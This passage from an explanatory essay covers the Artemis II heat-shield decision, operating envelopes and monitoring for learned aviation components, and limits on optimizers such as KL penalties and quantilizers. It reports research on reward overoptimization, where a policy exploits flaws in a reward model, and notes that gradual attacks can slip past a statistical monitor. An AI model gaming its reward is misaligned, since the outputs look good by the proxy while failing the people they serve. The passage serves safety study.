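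The comparison is partly valid, since both teams used a simplified model to justify a re-entry unlike any they had seen. But for Artemis II, NASA had checked the crack tool against the right material, in facilities it had upgraded to match the heating measured on Artemis I. Columbia's engineers had no tests with debris close to the right size. They also discounted a prediction of serious damage, whereas the crack tool and the arc-jet tests both indicated that the new path would cause less cracking.

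The New York Times' *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission* reports that Camarda would have paused the programme and assembled a team to model all the physics together, including the airflow, the heating and the spread of cracks. NASA's engineering and safety centre had worked on broadly similar analysis during the investigation. Camarda writes that a model of this kind by a retired NASA researcher could not predict how Avcoat breaks off either. That supports his view that nobody fully understood the problem, but it also suggests that NASA might have waited a long time for the model he wanted. His more practical complaint was that NASA had not first tried the new path without a crew.

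On 8 January 2026 Jared Isaacman, who had become NASA's administrator three weeks earlier, invited Camarda to a meeting with the engineers. He also invited Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with expertise in heat shields, and allowed two reporters to watch. The engineers spent more than three hours going through dozens of charts, including a lot of data NASA had never published.

Olivas had recently said he would be reluctant to fly on Orion. He agreed with Camarda that NASA lacked a complete physical explanation of the damage and could not predict how cracks would grow. But he was impressed by how well the crack tool matched the laboratory tests, and by the evidence that the crew would survive the loss of a whole block. After the meeting he said he would fly. Berger thought Camarda had softened too, but Zimmerman reports that Camarda denied this and said the meeting had not eased his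 concerns at all. Camarda also objected that he had no chance to present his case, so the reporters heard mainly NASA's.

NASA conceded that it could not predict everything the cracks might do, but argued that it did not need to. This answers Camarda's technical objection well, as long as the tests on the base covered the worst realistic damage. His complaint about the meeting also has merit. The dissenters had reached the head of the agency, which Thiokol's engineers never did, but Isaacman had said at the start that he accepted the decision to fly, so the meeting was better suited to explaining the decision than to changing it.

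The critics thought the mission would probably succeed. Ed Pope, an expert on heat-shield materials, told Scientific American that the risk of the shield failing was between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. Camarda guessed that the crew had a 95 per cent chance of returning safely, according to the news item *Artemis ii heat shield skip reentry* (2026). Both estimates imply a very high risk for a crewed flight.

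### The recovered shield

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down in the Pacific on 10 April with its crew unharmed. Before the flight, NASA's Orion manager said that the heat shield might lose some char, but much less than on Artemis I. In its first assessment, NASA (2026) reported that the losses were far fewer and smaller than on Artemis I, and consistent with the arc-jet tests.

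In October, NASA (2026) released detailed results confirming that the shield had performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports nine places with lost char, compared with 103 on Artemis I. NASA said that cracking and char loss were each about a tenth of the Artemis I level. Marín adds that inspectors found no wear around the separation bolts.

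These results are good evidence for NASA's explanation. If damage were proportional to heating time, cutting that time from 14 minutes to 8 would have reduced the 103 places to about 59. The fall to nine makes more sense if most of the damage came from the lull between the two dips, which the new path largely removed. The new shield also had no permeable areas, so on the old path it would probably have been damaged more than its predecessor. NASA had also made its prediction before the flight. With only one flight on each path, some unnoticed difference between the two shields could have contributed, but it would have to be large.

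NASA is still studying the shield. In August, engineers in Alabama began cutting out samples and X-raying the interior. They are also comparing laser scans from before and after the flight to measure how much material wore away. The X-rays may show cracks that formed without releasing char, which would be directly relevant to Camarda's question about how cracks grow.

However, the evidence applies mainly to this path. NASA says that missions returning from a lunar landing will need the skip entry, and it plans to protect those capsules with more permeable Avcoat. Artemis II tested neither the skip entry nor the more permeable Avcoat. It also did not show whether the composite base would protect a crew, because the base was never exposed.

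### Judging a decision by its outcome

The crew's safe return is much weaker evidence than the condition of the shield. Suppose that before the flight someone gave equal odds to two views, that the chance of losing the crew was 1 in 20, as Camarda guessed, or that it was 1 in 1,000. A safe return has a probability of 0.95 on the first view and 0.999 on the second. Afterwards, the probability of the more optimistic view should be

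0.999 / (0.999 + 0.95) = 0.51

The safe return has moved it by about one percentage point.

Camarda told Wattles before the landing that his greatest fear was NASA treating a safe return as proof that it makes decisions well. NASA had already made that mistake with the O-rings. Olivas, who supported the flight, shared Camarda's concern and said that people who get lucky sometimes conclude they are better than they are.

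It is fairer to judge a decision by what people knew at the time and what else they could have done than by how it turned out. Columbia's managers would have decided badly even if the wing had held, because they relied on models far outside their tested range when they could have asked for photographs. Sending Starliner home empty was sensible because no one could predict well how the thrusters would behave, and the astronauts could easily wait for another capsule.

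Artemis II is harder to judge. NASA found the cause of the damage, changed the flight to suit what it had tested, and checked what would happen if its prediction failed. Its reasoning about the shield was much better than that of Thiokol or Columbia's managers. But it put four people on the first flight along the new path when it could have sent an empty capsule, largely because an extra uncrewed flight would have taken more time and money. Whether the saving was worth the remaining risk depends on how large that risk was. One flight is little evidence of that, and NASA does not plan to repeat the mission with that shield. If the risk was 1 in 20, NASA would have had to fly the same mission 14 times before losing a crew became more likely than not.

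## Defining an operating envelope for a learned model

NASA could move Artemis II towards conditions that suited its heat shield because its engineers had worked out which conditions mattered. Engineers often know less about a machine-learning component because they don't write its rules. They choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training program sets those numbers to fit a large set of examples. The resulting model may recognize runways in photographs very reliably, even though nobody can say exactly which features of a photograph it depends on or what would make it fail.

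Designers usually define a learned component's envelope by writing an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the conditions in which they intend it to work. The idea comes from the car industry, where a self-driving taxi might be allowed to drive only on certain streets, below a certain speed and when it isn't snowing. For aircraft, Torens and Gupta (2025) suggest parameters such as altitude, lighting, rain, fog and geographical boundaries. One of their examples is a component that may operate only between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m.

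The operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions in which the component is permitted to operate. After writing it, engineers still have to show that the component works throughout those conditions.

### A take-off example

Kaakai and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical learned component that an aircraft uses during take-off. The aircraft's envelope covers the combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound) at which it may fly. The component's envelope is a small, low-altitude region of the aircraft's envelope, and the envelope of the learned model inside the component is smaller still.

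| Domain | Mach number | Altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Component, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 |
| Component, as operators turn out to use it | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 |
| Learned model inside the component | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 |

The model's domain does not extend below sea level because the designers have too few examples of take-offs from lower airfields. At those airfields, the component has to detect that the altitude is below zero and switch to a conventional program. The speed in the second row is higher because the requirements did not account for heavy cargo aircraft, which can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. The designers can either keep the component out of cargo aircraft or collect the data needed to extend its domain.

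Some unsuitable inputs look ordinary because they fall inside the domain. If a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000, the model will respond as if the aircraft were near the ground. A missing parameter can cause similar trouble. The designers in the example described the domain by altitude and Mach number but left out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day, and the model may respond as if the air were cooler. A pilot makes much the same mistake by using a V-n diagram drawn for a different weight.

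Kaakai and colleagues call the second kind of input a "novelty" and warn that monitoring may not detect it. If the designers had known to monitor temperature, they would have included it in the ODD. The best protection is to look hard for missing parameters before the component enters service.

### Aviation rules in 2026

Aviation authorities have not finished their rules for certifying learned components. In March 2024, EASA published guidance for systems that assist people or work under human oversight. In June 2026, it released a draft that adds systems operating with little or no human involvement. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards (EASA, 2026).

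EASA made its first formal proposal for rules in November 2025. The comment period closed in March, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first SAE ballot on it drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

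The first version of the standard will be narrow. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after approval, and only in components graded level C or lower on aviation's scale, where level A means a failure could be catastrophic. EASA set similar limits in its 2024 guidance, and allowed models that learn from unlabelled data only at level D.

These limits are sensible while nobody has much operating experience. Freezing the model keeps the tests relevant, because retraining would produce a different model from the one engineers tested. Excluding levels A and B limits the harm a failure can do, even if nobody can estimate how often failures will happen. But because of that exclusion, engineers still have no accepted method for the components whose failure would be most dangerous.

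Even at the lower levels, developers have to work out much of the method themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into an ODD for the learned part.

### Safety reserves in machine learning

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, takes four general strategies from safety engineering and finds a version of each for learned models.

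| Strategy | Engineering example | Machine-learning version |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen | Using models that people can interpret, and only inputs that are causes of the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A factor of safety | Limiting the worst error across uncertain conditions |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | Letting the model decline to answer, so that a person decides |
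| Procedural safeguards | Audits and posted warnings | Opening code and data to inspection, and designing software that warns its users |

If most photographs of blocked runways in a training set came from one camera, a model might learn to recognize the camera instead of the obstruction. People could spot that in a model simple enough to read. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that explaining a complex model afterwards does not give the same protection, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

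Safety reserves are the closest equivalent to the factor of safety. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training data. That works well if the data resemble the conditions of use, but engineers may not know whether they do. Let θ stand for the unknown conditions, R(h, θ) for the average error of model h in those conditions, and R*(θ) for the lowest error that any available model could achieve if the designers knew θ. Varshney's proposal is to choose the model that minimizes

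max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

or the corresponding difference, R(h, θ) − R*(θ). The ratio plays the part of a safety factor, and the difference that of an additive margin.

Suppose engineers are choosing between two models that detect runway obstructions. An aircraft might operate only by day or only by night, and nobody knows which.

| | Error by day | Error at night | Largest ratio | Largest difference |
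|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 2% | 5% | – | – |
| Model A | 2% | 12% | 2.4 | 7 points |
| Model B | 4% | 6% | 2.0 | 2 points |

If 95 per cent of the training photographs show daylight, A has an average error of 2.5 per cent and B has 4.1 per cent, so ordinary training favours A. Varshney's rule favours B by either measure. Like a heavier wing, B has a drawback, because it makes twice as many errors by day as A.

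This reserve protects against less than the extra strength in a wing does, because a stronger wing also helps against loads that nobody thought of. The worst case over θ includes only the conditions on the engineers' list, so if they considered day and night but not fog, Model B may be no better in fog than Model A. The rule helps when engineers don't know which of several known conditions will occur, but helps much less with conditions that nobody has imagined.

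### Manheim's safety envelopes

Another approach is to leave the learned model unchanged and limit its actions. Manheim argues that people often use machine learning because it acts faster than they can, so requiring a person to approve every action would remove that advantage. With a safety envelope, people set limits in advance and the model can choose any action within them. Runtime assurance is one way to enforce such limits.

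Manheim's rule for the gap between self-driving cars can be written as a formula. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v behind another at speed u, and starts to brake a reaction time t after the front car does. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

v·t + v² / (2b) − u² / (2c)

where b is its own braking rate and c is that of the front car. If both are travelling at 30 metres per second, the reaction time is half a second, and the braking rates are 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap has to be 15 + 75 − 56, or about 34 metres. The calculation holds however the car's driving software works, so engineers can use a learned model that they do not understand.

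They do have to understand the braking, because Manheim's condition requires the dynamics to be fully known. On ice the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, while a car in front with studded tyres brakes at 3. The necessary gap is then 90 metres, and the proof that 34 metres is enough no longer applies.

The rule also depends on correct information about the car in front, which in practice often comes from another learned model that interprets camera images. If that model fails to detect the car, the rule will allow a collision. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the task for an emergency braking system as showing that braking from any state in a known safe set keeps the car within that set. But they stress that a car on a public road operates in an "open context", which nobody can specify completely, and that its sensors give a noisy and incomplete picture. This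 kind of envelope can make a learned driving policy safe, but not learned perception.

Manheim proposes a "dynamic safety envelope" for systems whose dynamics are only partly known, in which people adjust the limits as conditions change. His example is a program that bans accounts for spreading propaganda and learns from live data. An attacker could post messages designed to make the program ban innocent people. A separate statistical monitor would watch for sudden changes in the behaviour of accounts, and could stop the program or exclude the new data until someone had reviewed them. People could then work at their own speed without having to approve every ban. Manheim calls the idea a stopgap, and its protection is weaker than a proof, since an attacker who changed the messages gradually might not set off the monitor.

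### Why coverage is hard

Engineers need evidence from the whole of an ODD to validate it, and the amount they need grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose they have tested a component thoroughly over the lower 90 per cent of every parameter's range. With two parameters, the tested region covers 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of the domain. With 10 parameters it covers 35 per cent, and with 100 it covers about 0.003 per cent. A randomly chosen point in the 100-parameter domain has, on average, ten parameters in the untested tenth of their range, and one is enough to put the point outside the tested region. To cover 90 per cent of that domain, engineers would have to test 99.9 per cent of every parameter's range.

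This arithmetic treats all combinations as equally likely, which they rarely are. Engineers can concentrate their tests on the conditions they expect to be common, which gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate. But they then run few tests on the rare combinations, some of which may be the most dangerous.

In its guidance, EASA asks for test data that cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness", but does not define that level. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to show that coverage is complete enough, and illustrates it with an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The system's ODD has only five variables: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they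 are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins gives about 55 million combinations. The team had 1.97 million rows of test data, which could cover less than 4 per cent of the combinations even if each row fell into a different one.

For their demonstration, Stefani and colleagues gave the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice one bin each, which left 192,000 combinations. They then used physics to rule out combinations that could not matter. For example, if the aircraft will be closest in two seconds and each can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, their height difference can shrink by at most about 213 feet, so a pair 1,500 feet apart in height is safe and needs no test. This removed about 60 per cent of the combinations and left a list of those that still needed testing.

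The list shows engineers where their evidence is missing. Coverage is still a modest standard of evidence, because a single test anywhere in a combination counts as covering it. Each combination spans 30 feet of height difference, and the model could give good advice at one end of that range and bad advice at the other. Stefani and colleagues accept that coverage is necessary but does not guarantee correct behaviour.

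The collision-avoidance system is also an easy case, because its inputs are a few physical quantities with known relationships. But even a small greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 input values. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that complete testing of the ODD is not feasible for images and video.

### Interpolation in many dimensions

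Engineers trust interpolation more than extrapolation, so it would help to know whether a new photograph lies within the range of a model's training data. One natural definition of that range is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost never lies inside the hull.

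For example, if the data have 100 coordinates, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, a typical new point lies about √100, or 10, units from the centre. It can be inside the hull only if at least one training point reaches that far out in the same direction. Along any one direction, the training points' positions follow a standard normal distribution, so each point has a chance of about 8 in a trillion trillion of lying more than 10 units out. Even with a billion training points, the chance that any of them reaches far enough is less than 1 in 100 trillion.

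A common reply is that real data do not vary freely in every direction. A photograph of a runway has thousands of pixels, but most of the differences between such photographs might come from a dozen causes, such as the aircraft's position, the angle of the camera and the weather. If so, the training data may be quite dense across the conditions that matter.

Balestriero and colleagues answer that data produced by a few causes can still curve through many dimensions, and the hull depends on all of those dimensions. This is correct, but it also shows why the hull is a poor guide to reliability. If all the data lie on a circle, a new point on the circle is always outside the polygon formed by the old ones, however many there are, yet a model that has learned the circle's shape can easily fill the gap between two neighbours. Image models also do well on many new photographs that lie outside the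 hull of their training data.

The number of causes therefore matters more than the number of pixels, but engineers rarely have a complete list of the causes. If every training photograph was taken through a clean lens, the training data don't cover ice on the lens, however densely they cover the other causes. The designers of the collision-avoidance system know all five of its inputs, but designers of a model that takes photographs may learn about a missing cause only after the model fails.

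### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Because engineers cannot list every condition in advance, many systems also try to recognize unfamiliar inputs during operation. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. If the detector raises an alarm, the system can ask a person to decide or switch to a conventional program. Most detectors use one of these measures:

- **Confidence.** A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the detector flags inputs for which even the highest is low.
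- **Distance.** The detector compares the model's internal representation of an input with those of the training examples, and flags inputs that are far away.
- **Density.** A separate model estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, and the detector flags improbable ones.

A model's confidence can be a badly misleading guide to whether an input resembles its training data. Suppose a model distinguishes cats from dogs by weight, and the logarithm of the odds that an animal is a dog is (weight in kilograms − 8) / 2. The model gives an 8-kilogram animal a 50 per cent probability of being a dog, so a detector that flags low-confidence predictions flags it, although animals of that size are common in the training data. The probability rises to 95 per cent for a 14-kilogram animal. For a 500-kilogram horse it is almost 100 per cent, so the detector does not flag the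 horse.

Varshney explains that low confidence usually means an input is close to the boundary between two answers. Where training data are plentiful, inputs near the boundary really are harder to classify, but where there are none, the form of the model alone determines where the boundary lies, so an input's distance from it means very little. Varshney recommends sending rare combinations of features to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

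Li and colleagues (2025) extend this criticism to distance-based detection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A model trained on cats and dogs learns features that separate cats from dogs, but it need not learn features that distinguish either from an aeroplane. It may therefore place an aeroplane close to the dogs and an unusual dog far from them. They find that larger models and more training data do not solve the problem, because the model is still trained to separate known classes rather than to detect unfamiliar inputs.

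Density seems to be a better test, but it can fail in many dimensions. In the example with 100 normal coordinates, the density is highest at the exact centre, while almost all the data lie about 10 units away. A detector that accepts any input of high density would accept the centre, even though the centre resembles none of the data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports a similar failure with images. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data.

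Even a detector that works fairly well may raise too many false alarms. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. With a camera that takes ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. If 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, only about 1 alarm in 500 is genuine. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar images. Pilots would probably switch off a system that interrupted them so often, as the designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system feared.

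Checking the ODD's own parameters is more dependable than using a detector. Engineers can tell whether the air is too cold or the hour too late with a thermometer and a clock, and they know how accurate those instruments are. Such checks cannot catch a condition that the designers left out, so it makes sense to use a detector as well, as long as nobody treats the absence of an alarm as evidence that an input is safe.

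An alarm is also useful only if there is time to respond. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that people can review decisions that take minutes or days, but a system acting within milliseconds can only stop in some reasonable way. An aircraft in flight has to switch to a backup that works in the conditions that set off the alarm.

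## Limiting how far an optimizer moves from checked behaviour

When an optimizer's search tends to lead towards unfamiliar cases, detecting them is not enough. Developers of language models therefore often also limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour.

### The penalized objective

Developers cannot ask people to judge every answer a chatbot gives during training, so they build a proxy. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

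The chatbot's behaviour before this last step is the reference policy, which gives every possible answer to a question some probability. The compared answers usually come from this policy or one like it, so the reward model is most reliable near it. Developers therefore train the chatbot to maximize

expected proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

The KL divergence is the average of ln(new probability / reference probability) over the answers that the new policy gives. It is zero if the policy has not changed. If the new policy doubles the probability of half the answers and never gives the others, it is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

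This amounts to an envelope centred on the reference policy, with the probabilities of different answers as its coordinates instead of speed and load. It has no fixed edge, because the optimizer can move further out as long as the extra proxy reward outweighs the penalty. A larger β keeps the optimizer closer to the reference policy.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(proxy reward / β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer, one of which exploits a flaw in the reward model:

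| | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The result depends heavily on β:

| | KL divergence (nats) | Probability of exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| β = 2 | 0.03 | 1.1% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| β = 1 | 0.49 | 11% | 0.77 | 0.09 |
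| β = 0.5 | 6.2 | 93% | 4.7 | −0.90 |

With β = 2, the model gives good answers more often and the true reward rises. With a smaller β, the model mostly uses the exploit, and the true reward falls while the proxy keeps improving, a pattern called overoptimization. A developer who could see only the proxy column would choose the row with the lowest true reward.

### How true reward rises and falls

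Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimized against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

They optimized in two ways. One was best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

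best-of-n: d × (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a / 2b and is back at zero at twice that distance, so a policy with four times the best KL divergence is no better than the reference.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

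Two of the results from 2022 are less encouraging for using KL divergence as a limit. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit that works for one method may be wrong for the other. Adding the KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. It only made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

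The curves also don't tell a developer where to stop, because finding the peak requires the gold reward, which is missing in real training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, look for a limit that depends on something developers do know, the number of comparisons behind the reward model. In their mathematical model, the true gain can be no larger than

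σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, loosening it further cannot raise this ceiling and risks overoptimization. Each extra nat of useful divergence therefore takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

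They tested how the gain depends on the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward closely followed the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. That square root grows by only 40 per cent over the range tested. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M itself fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that more data widens the envelope very slowly.

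### When errors have heavy tails

KL divergence is an average, so a policy can change a few answers enormously and still have a small divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a limit on KL divergence can therefore fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

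For example, suppose the proxy sometimes hugely overrates an answer, and the chance of a score above t is 1/t². Scores above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A new policy gives such answers once in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its average proxy reward rises by about 20, because those answers have an average score of two million. Its KL divergence is about

0.00001 × (ln 10,000,000 − 1) = 0.00015 nats

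Almost any limit would permit a change that affects only one answer in 100,000. The other 99,999 are as good as before, so people gain essentially nothing from the higher average score unless the rare changed answers have extreme true value. If the scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 20² / 2, or 200 nats.

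The theorem shows that such policies exist, though training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can make the true reward arbitrarily high. The scores from two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. A deliberate search for strange, high-scoring text found only modest scores, on text so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence for almost no gain.

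That is fairly good evidence about those two models. But errors and quality are probably not independent in practice, since a flaw in a reward model often raises the scores of particular kinds of bad answer. Developers can rule out the extreme case by capping the reward, but this still leaves the ordinary overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

### A bound for a robot's planner

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies robots that optimize while they operate. The reference is a cloned policy, learned by imitating demonstrations. At each step, the planner makes 256 noisy copies of the plan this policy would follow, simulates them, and scores the results with a reward model trained on preferences. It then carries out the first action of a weighted average of the plans. A gentle search weights the plans nearly equally, while a hard search gives almost all the weight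 to the plan with the top score.

They measure distance with the chi-squared divergence. If w is the factor by which the planner raises a plan's weight above an equal share, chi-squared is the average of (w − 1)² over all the plans. Unlike KL divergence, it grows very fast when a few plans get most of the weight. The bound is

true gain ≥ proxy gain − error spread × √chi-squared

The error spread is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the 256 plans. An error that raises every score equally does no harm, because it does not change which plans rank highest. The difference between proxy gain and true gain is the average of (w − 1) × error, which cannot exceed the product of the two spreads, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

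If the planner divides the weight equally among the best k of N plans, √chi-squared is √(N/k − 1). Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a spread of 1, and the error spread is 0.5:

| Plans that share the weight | Proxy gain | √chi-squared | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| Best 64 | 1.27 | 1.73 | +0.40 |
| Best 32 | 1.65 | 2.65 | +0.32 |
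| Best 16 | 1.97 | 3.87 | +0.03 |
| Single best | 2.8 | 16.0 | −5.2 |

The very low figure for the single best plan describes a possible case. If the scorer overrates one plan by 8 and is right about the other 255, its error spread is 0.5, and that plan may well have the highest score. Using more computing power to score four times as many plans raises the best score only to about 3.2 but doubles the largest possible error, so the guarantee falls to about −12.7.

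Bakshi and Bose also derive the weights that give the best guarantee. Plans below a cut-off get no weight, and above it the weight grows in proportion to the score. If the spread of the errors is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no search can guarantee a gain, and the planner should weight all plans equally.

The bound applies to a plan drawn at random according to the weights, but the planner carries out an average of plans, which could in principle be worse than any of them. The measured difference was small on nearly every task.

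### What happened to the robots

The experiments used simulated robots. Crowd workers supplied the preference labels for two walking robots, the cheetah and the hopper. In other tasks an arm opened a drawer or slid a plate, and the labels came from a program or from Bakshi and Bose themselves. Hard search cut the true return, the total true reward over a run, by up to 76 per cent compared with the cloned policy. Yet the scorers predicted 75 to 97 per cent of the labels held out of training.

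| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Hard search, learned scorer | Hard search, perfect scorer | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, crowd | 412 | 262 | 980 | 357 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 356 | 396 | 539 |
| Drawer, 500 from program | 898 | 504 | 1,090 | 840 |
| Drawer, 300 from a person | 898 | 216 | 1,090 | 852 |
| Plate, 500 from program | 1,111 | 436 | 1,139 | 959 |

Planning with the true reward (the perfect-scorer column) did much better on every task except the hopper, where hard search itself made the robot fall. The scorer's mistakes therefore explain most of the damage on the other tasks. But hard search with a learned scorer helped on the window-opening task, so searching against a proxy does not always make results worse.

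The scorer trained on a person's drawer labels had the highest accuracy, 97 per cent, but gave the worst result. With hard search, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. In the recorded runs, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The person could not choose in 55 of the 300 comparisons because the two clips looked too similar. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, the drawer opened in 6 runs out of 10. When they kept only the pairs the person had decided, still ordered by true return, the drawer never opened. The planner chooses among slight variations of one plan, so it depends on the close comparisons that people find hardest.

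Accuracy on held-out labels measures how well a scorer ranks recorded examples, but planning depends on how well it ranks the planner's own proposals. The same problem arises in engineering when the test article is not representative of what goes into service. One drawer scorer got 88 per cent of held-out labels right, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the proposed plans.

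The calibrated rule in the last column checks the scorer on the proposals themselves. An evaluator ranks the two proposals in each of 100 pairs. The planner then estimates the correlation as sin(π(c − ½)), where c is the share of pairs that the scorer orders the same way. If they agree on 83 pairs, the estimate is about 0.86, which implies an error spread of about half the spread of the scores, as in the worked example. If they agree on only 50, the estimate is zero and the planner does not search.

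When the evaluator ranked by true return, the rule kept 86 to 94 per cent of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks with program labels, and the robot succeeded in every run. With the person's drawer labels, the rule switched the search off. The rule was the safest method tested, but it lost some of the benefit of searching on the window task.

A real robot has no access to true returns, so a person would have to rank the pairs. If that person shares a mistake with whoever labelled the training data, the evaluator and the scorer will agree for the wrong reason, and the rule will allow too much search. The drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs when the person whose labels had trained the drawer scorer also did the calibration, and in all 10 when a different person did it. Part of the problem was that both people called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties, which left only the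 easier pairs to count. After a correction for this, the drawer also opened in all 10 runs with the first person's calibration. But correcting for ties cannot remove a bias that the labeller and the scorer share, and an independent evaluator would remove it only if the evaluator had a different bias or none.

Collecting labels on the planner's own runs helped most. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels this way, hard search on the drawer scored 834 instead of 504. Flight-test teams do something similar when they measure damping at each new speed before going faster.

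The experiments used small networks and simulated tasks, mostly with 10 runs per result, so the percentages may not carry over to other robots. The bound is proved mathematically and holds for any scorer, but applying it requires knowing the spread of the scorer's errors.

### Quantilizers

An optimizer that gives equal weight to the best 64 of 256 plans is a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the options by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the reference policy's probability, and picks at random within that fraction instead of choosing the single best option.

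A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. For any measure of harm that is never negative, expected harm therefore grows by at most the same factor. If the reference policy causes an accident once in a million decisions and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if the designer does not know what the accident is, how the proxy is wrong or whether its errors have heavy tails.

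This limit is stronger than a KL limit, as the heavy-tailed example shows. In that example, answers with a reference probability of one in a trillion became ten million times as likely with almost no increase in KL divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely, raising their probability to no more than one in ten billion.

The protection depends on how safe the reference policy is, since a risk that is already unacceptable could become up to 100 times as large. It also weakens over a series of decisions. If a robot chooses from the better half of its options at each of 10 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the reference policy. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but then the robot can't easily react to what happens along the way.

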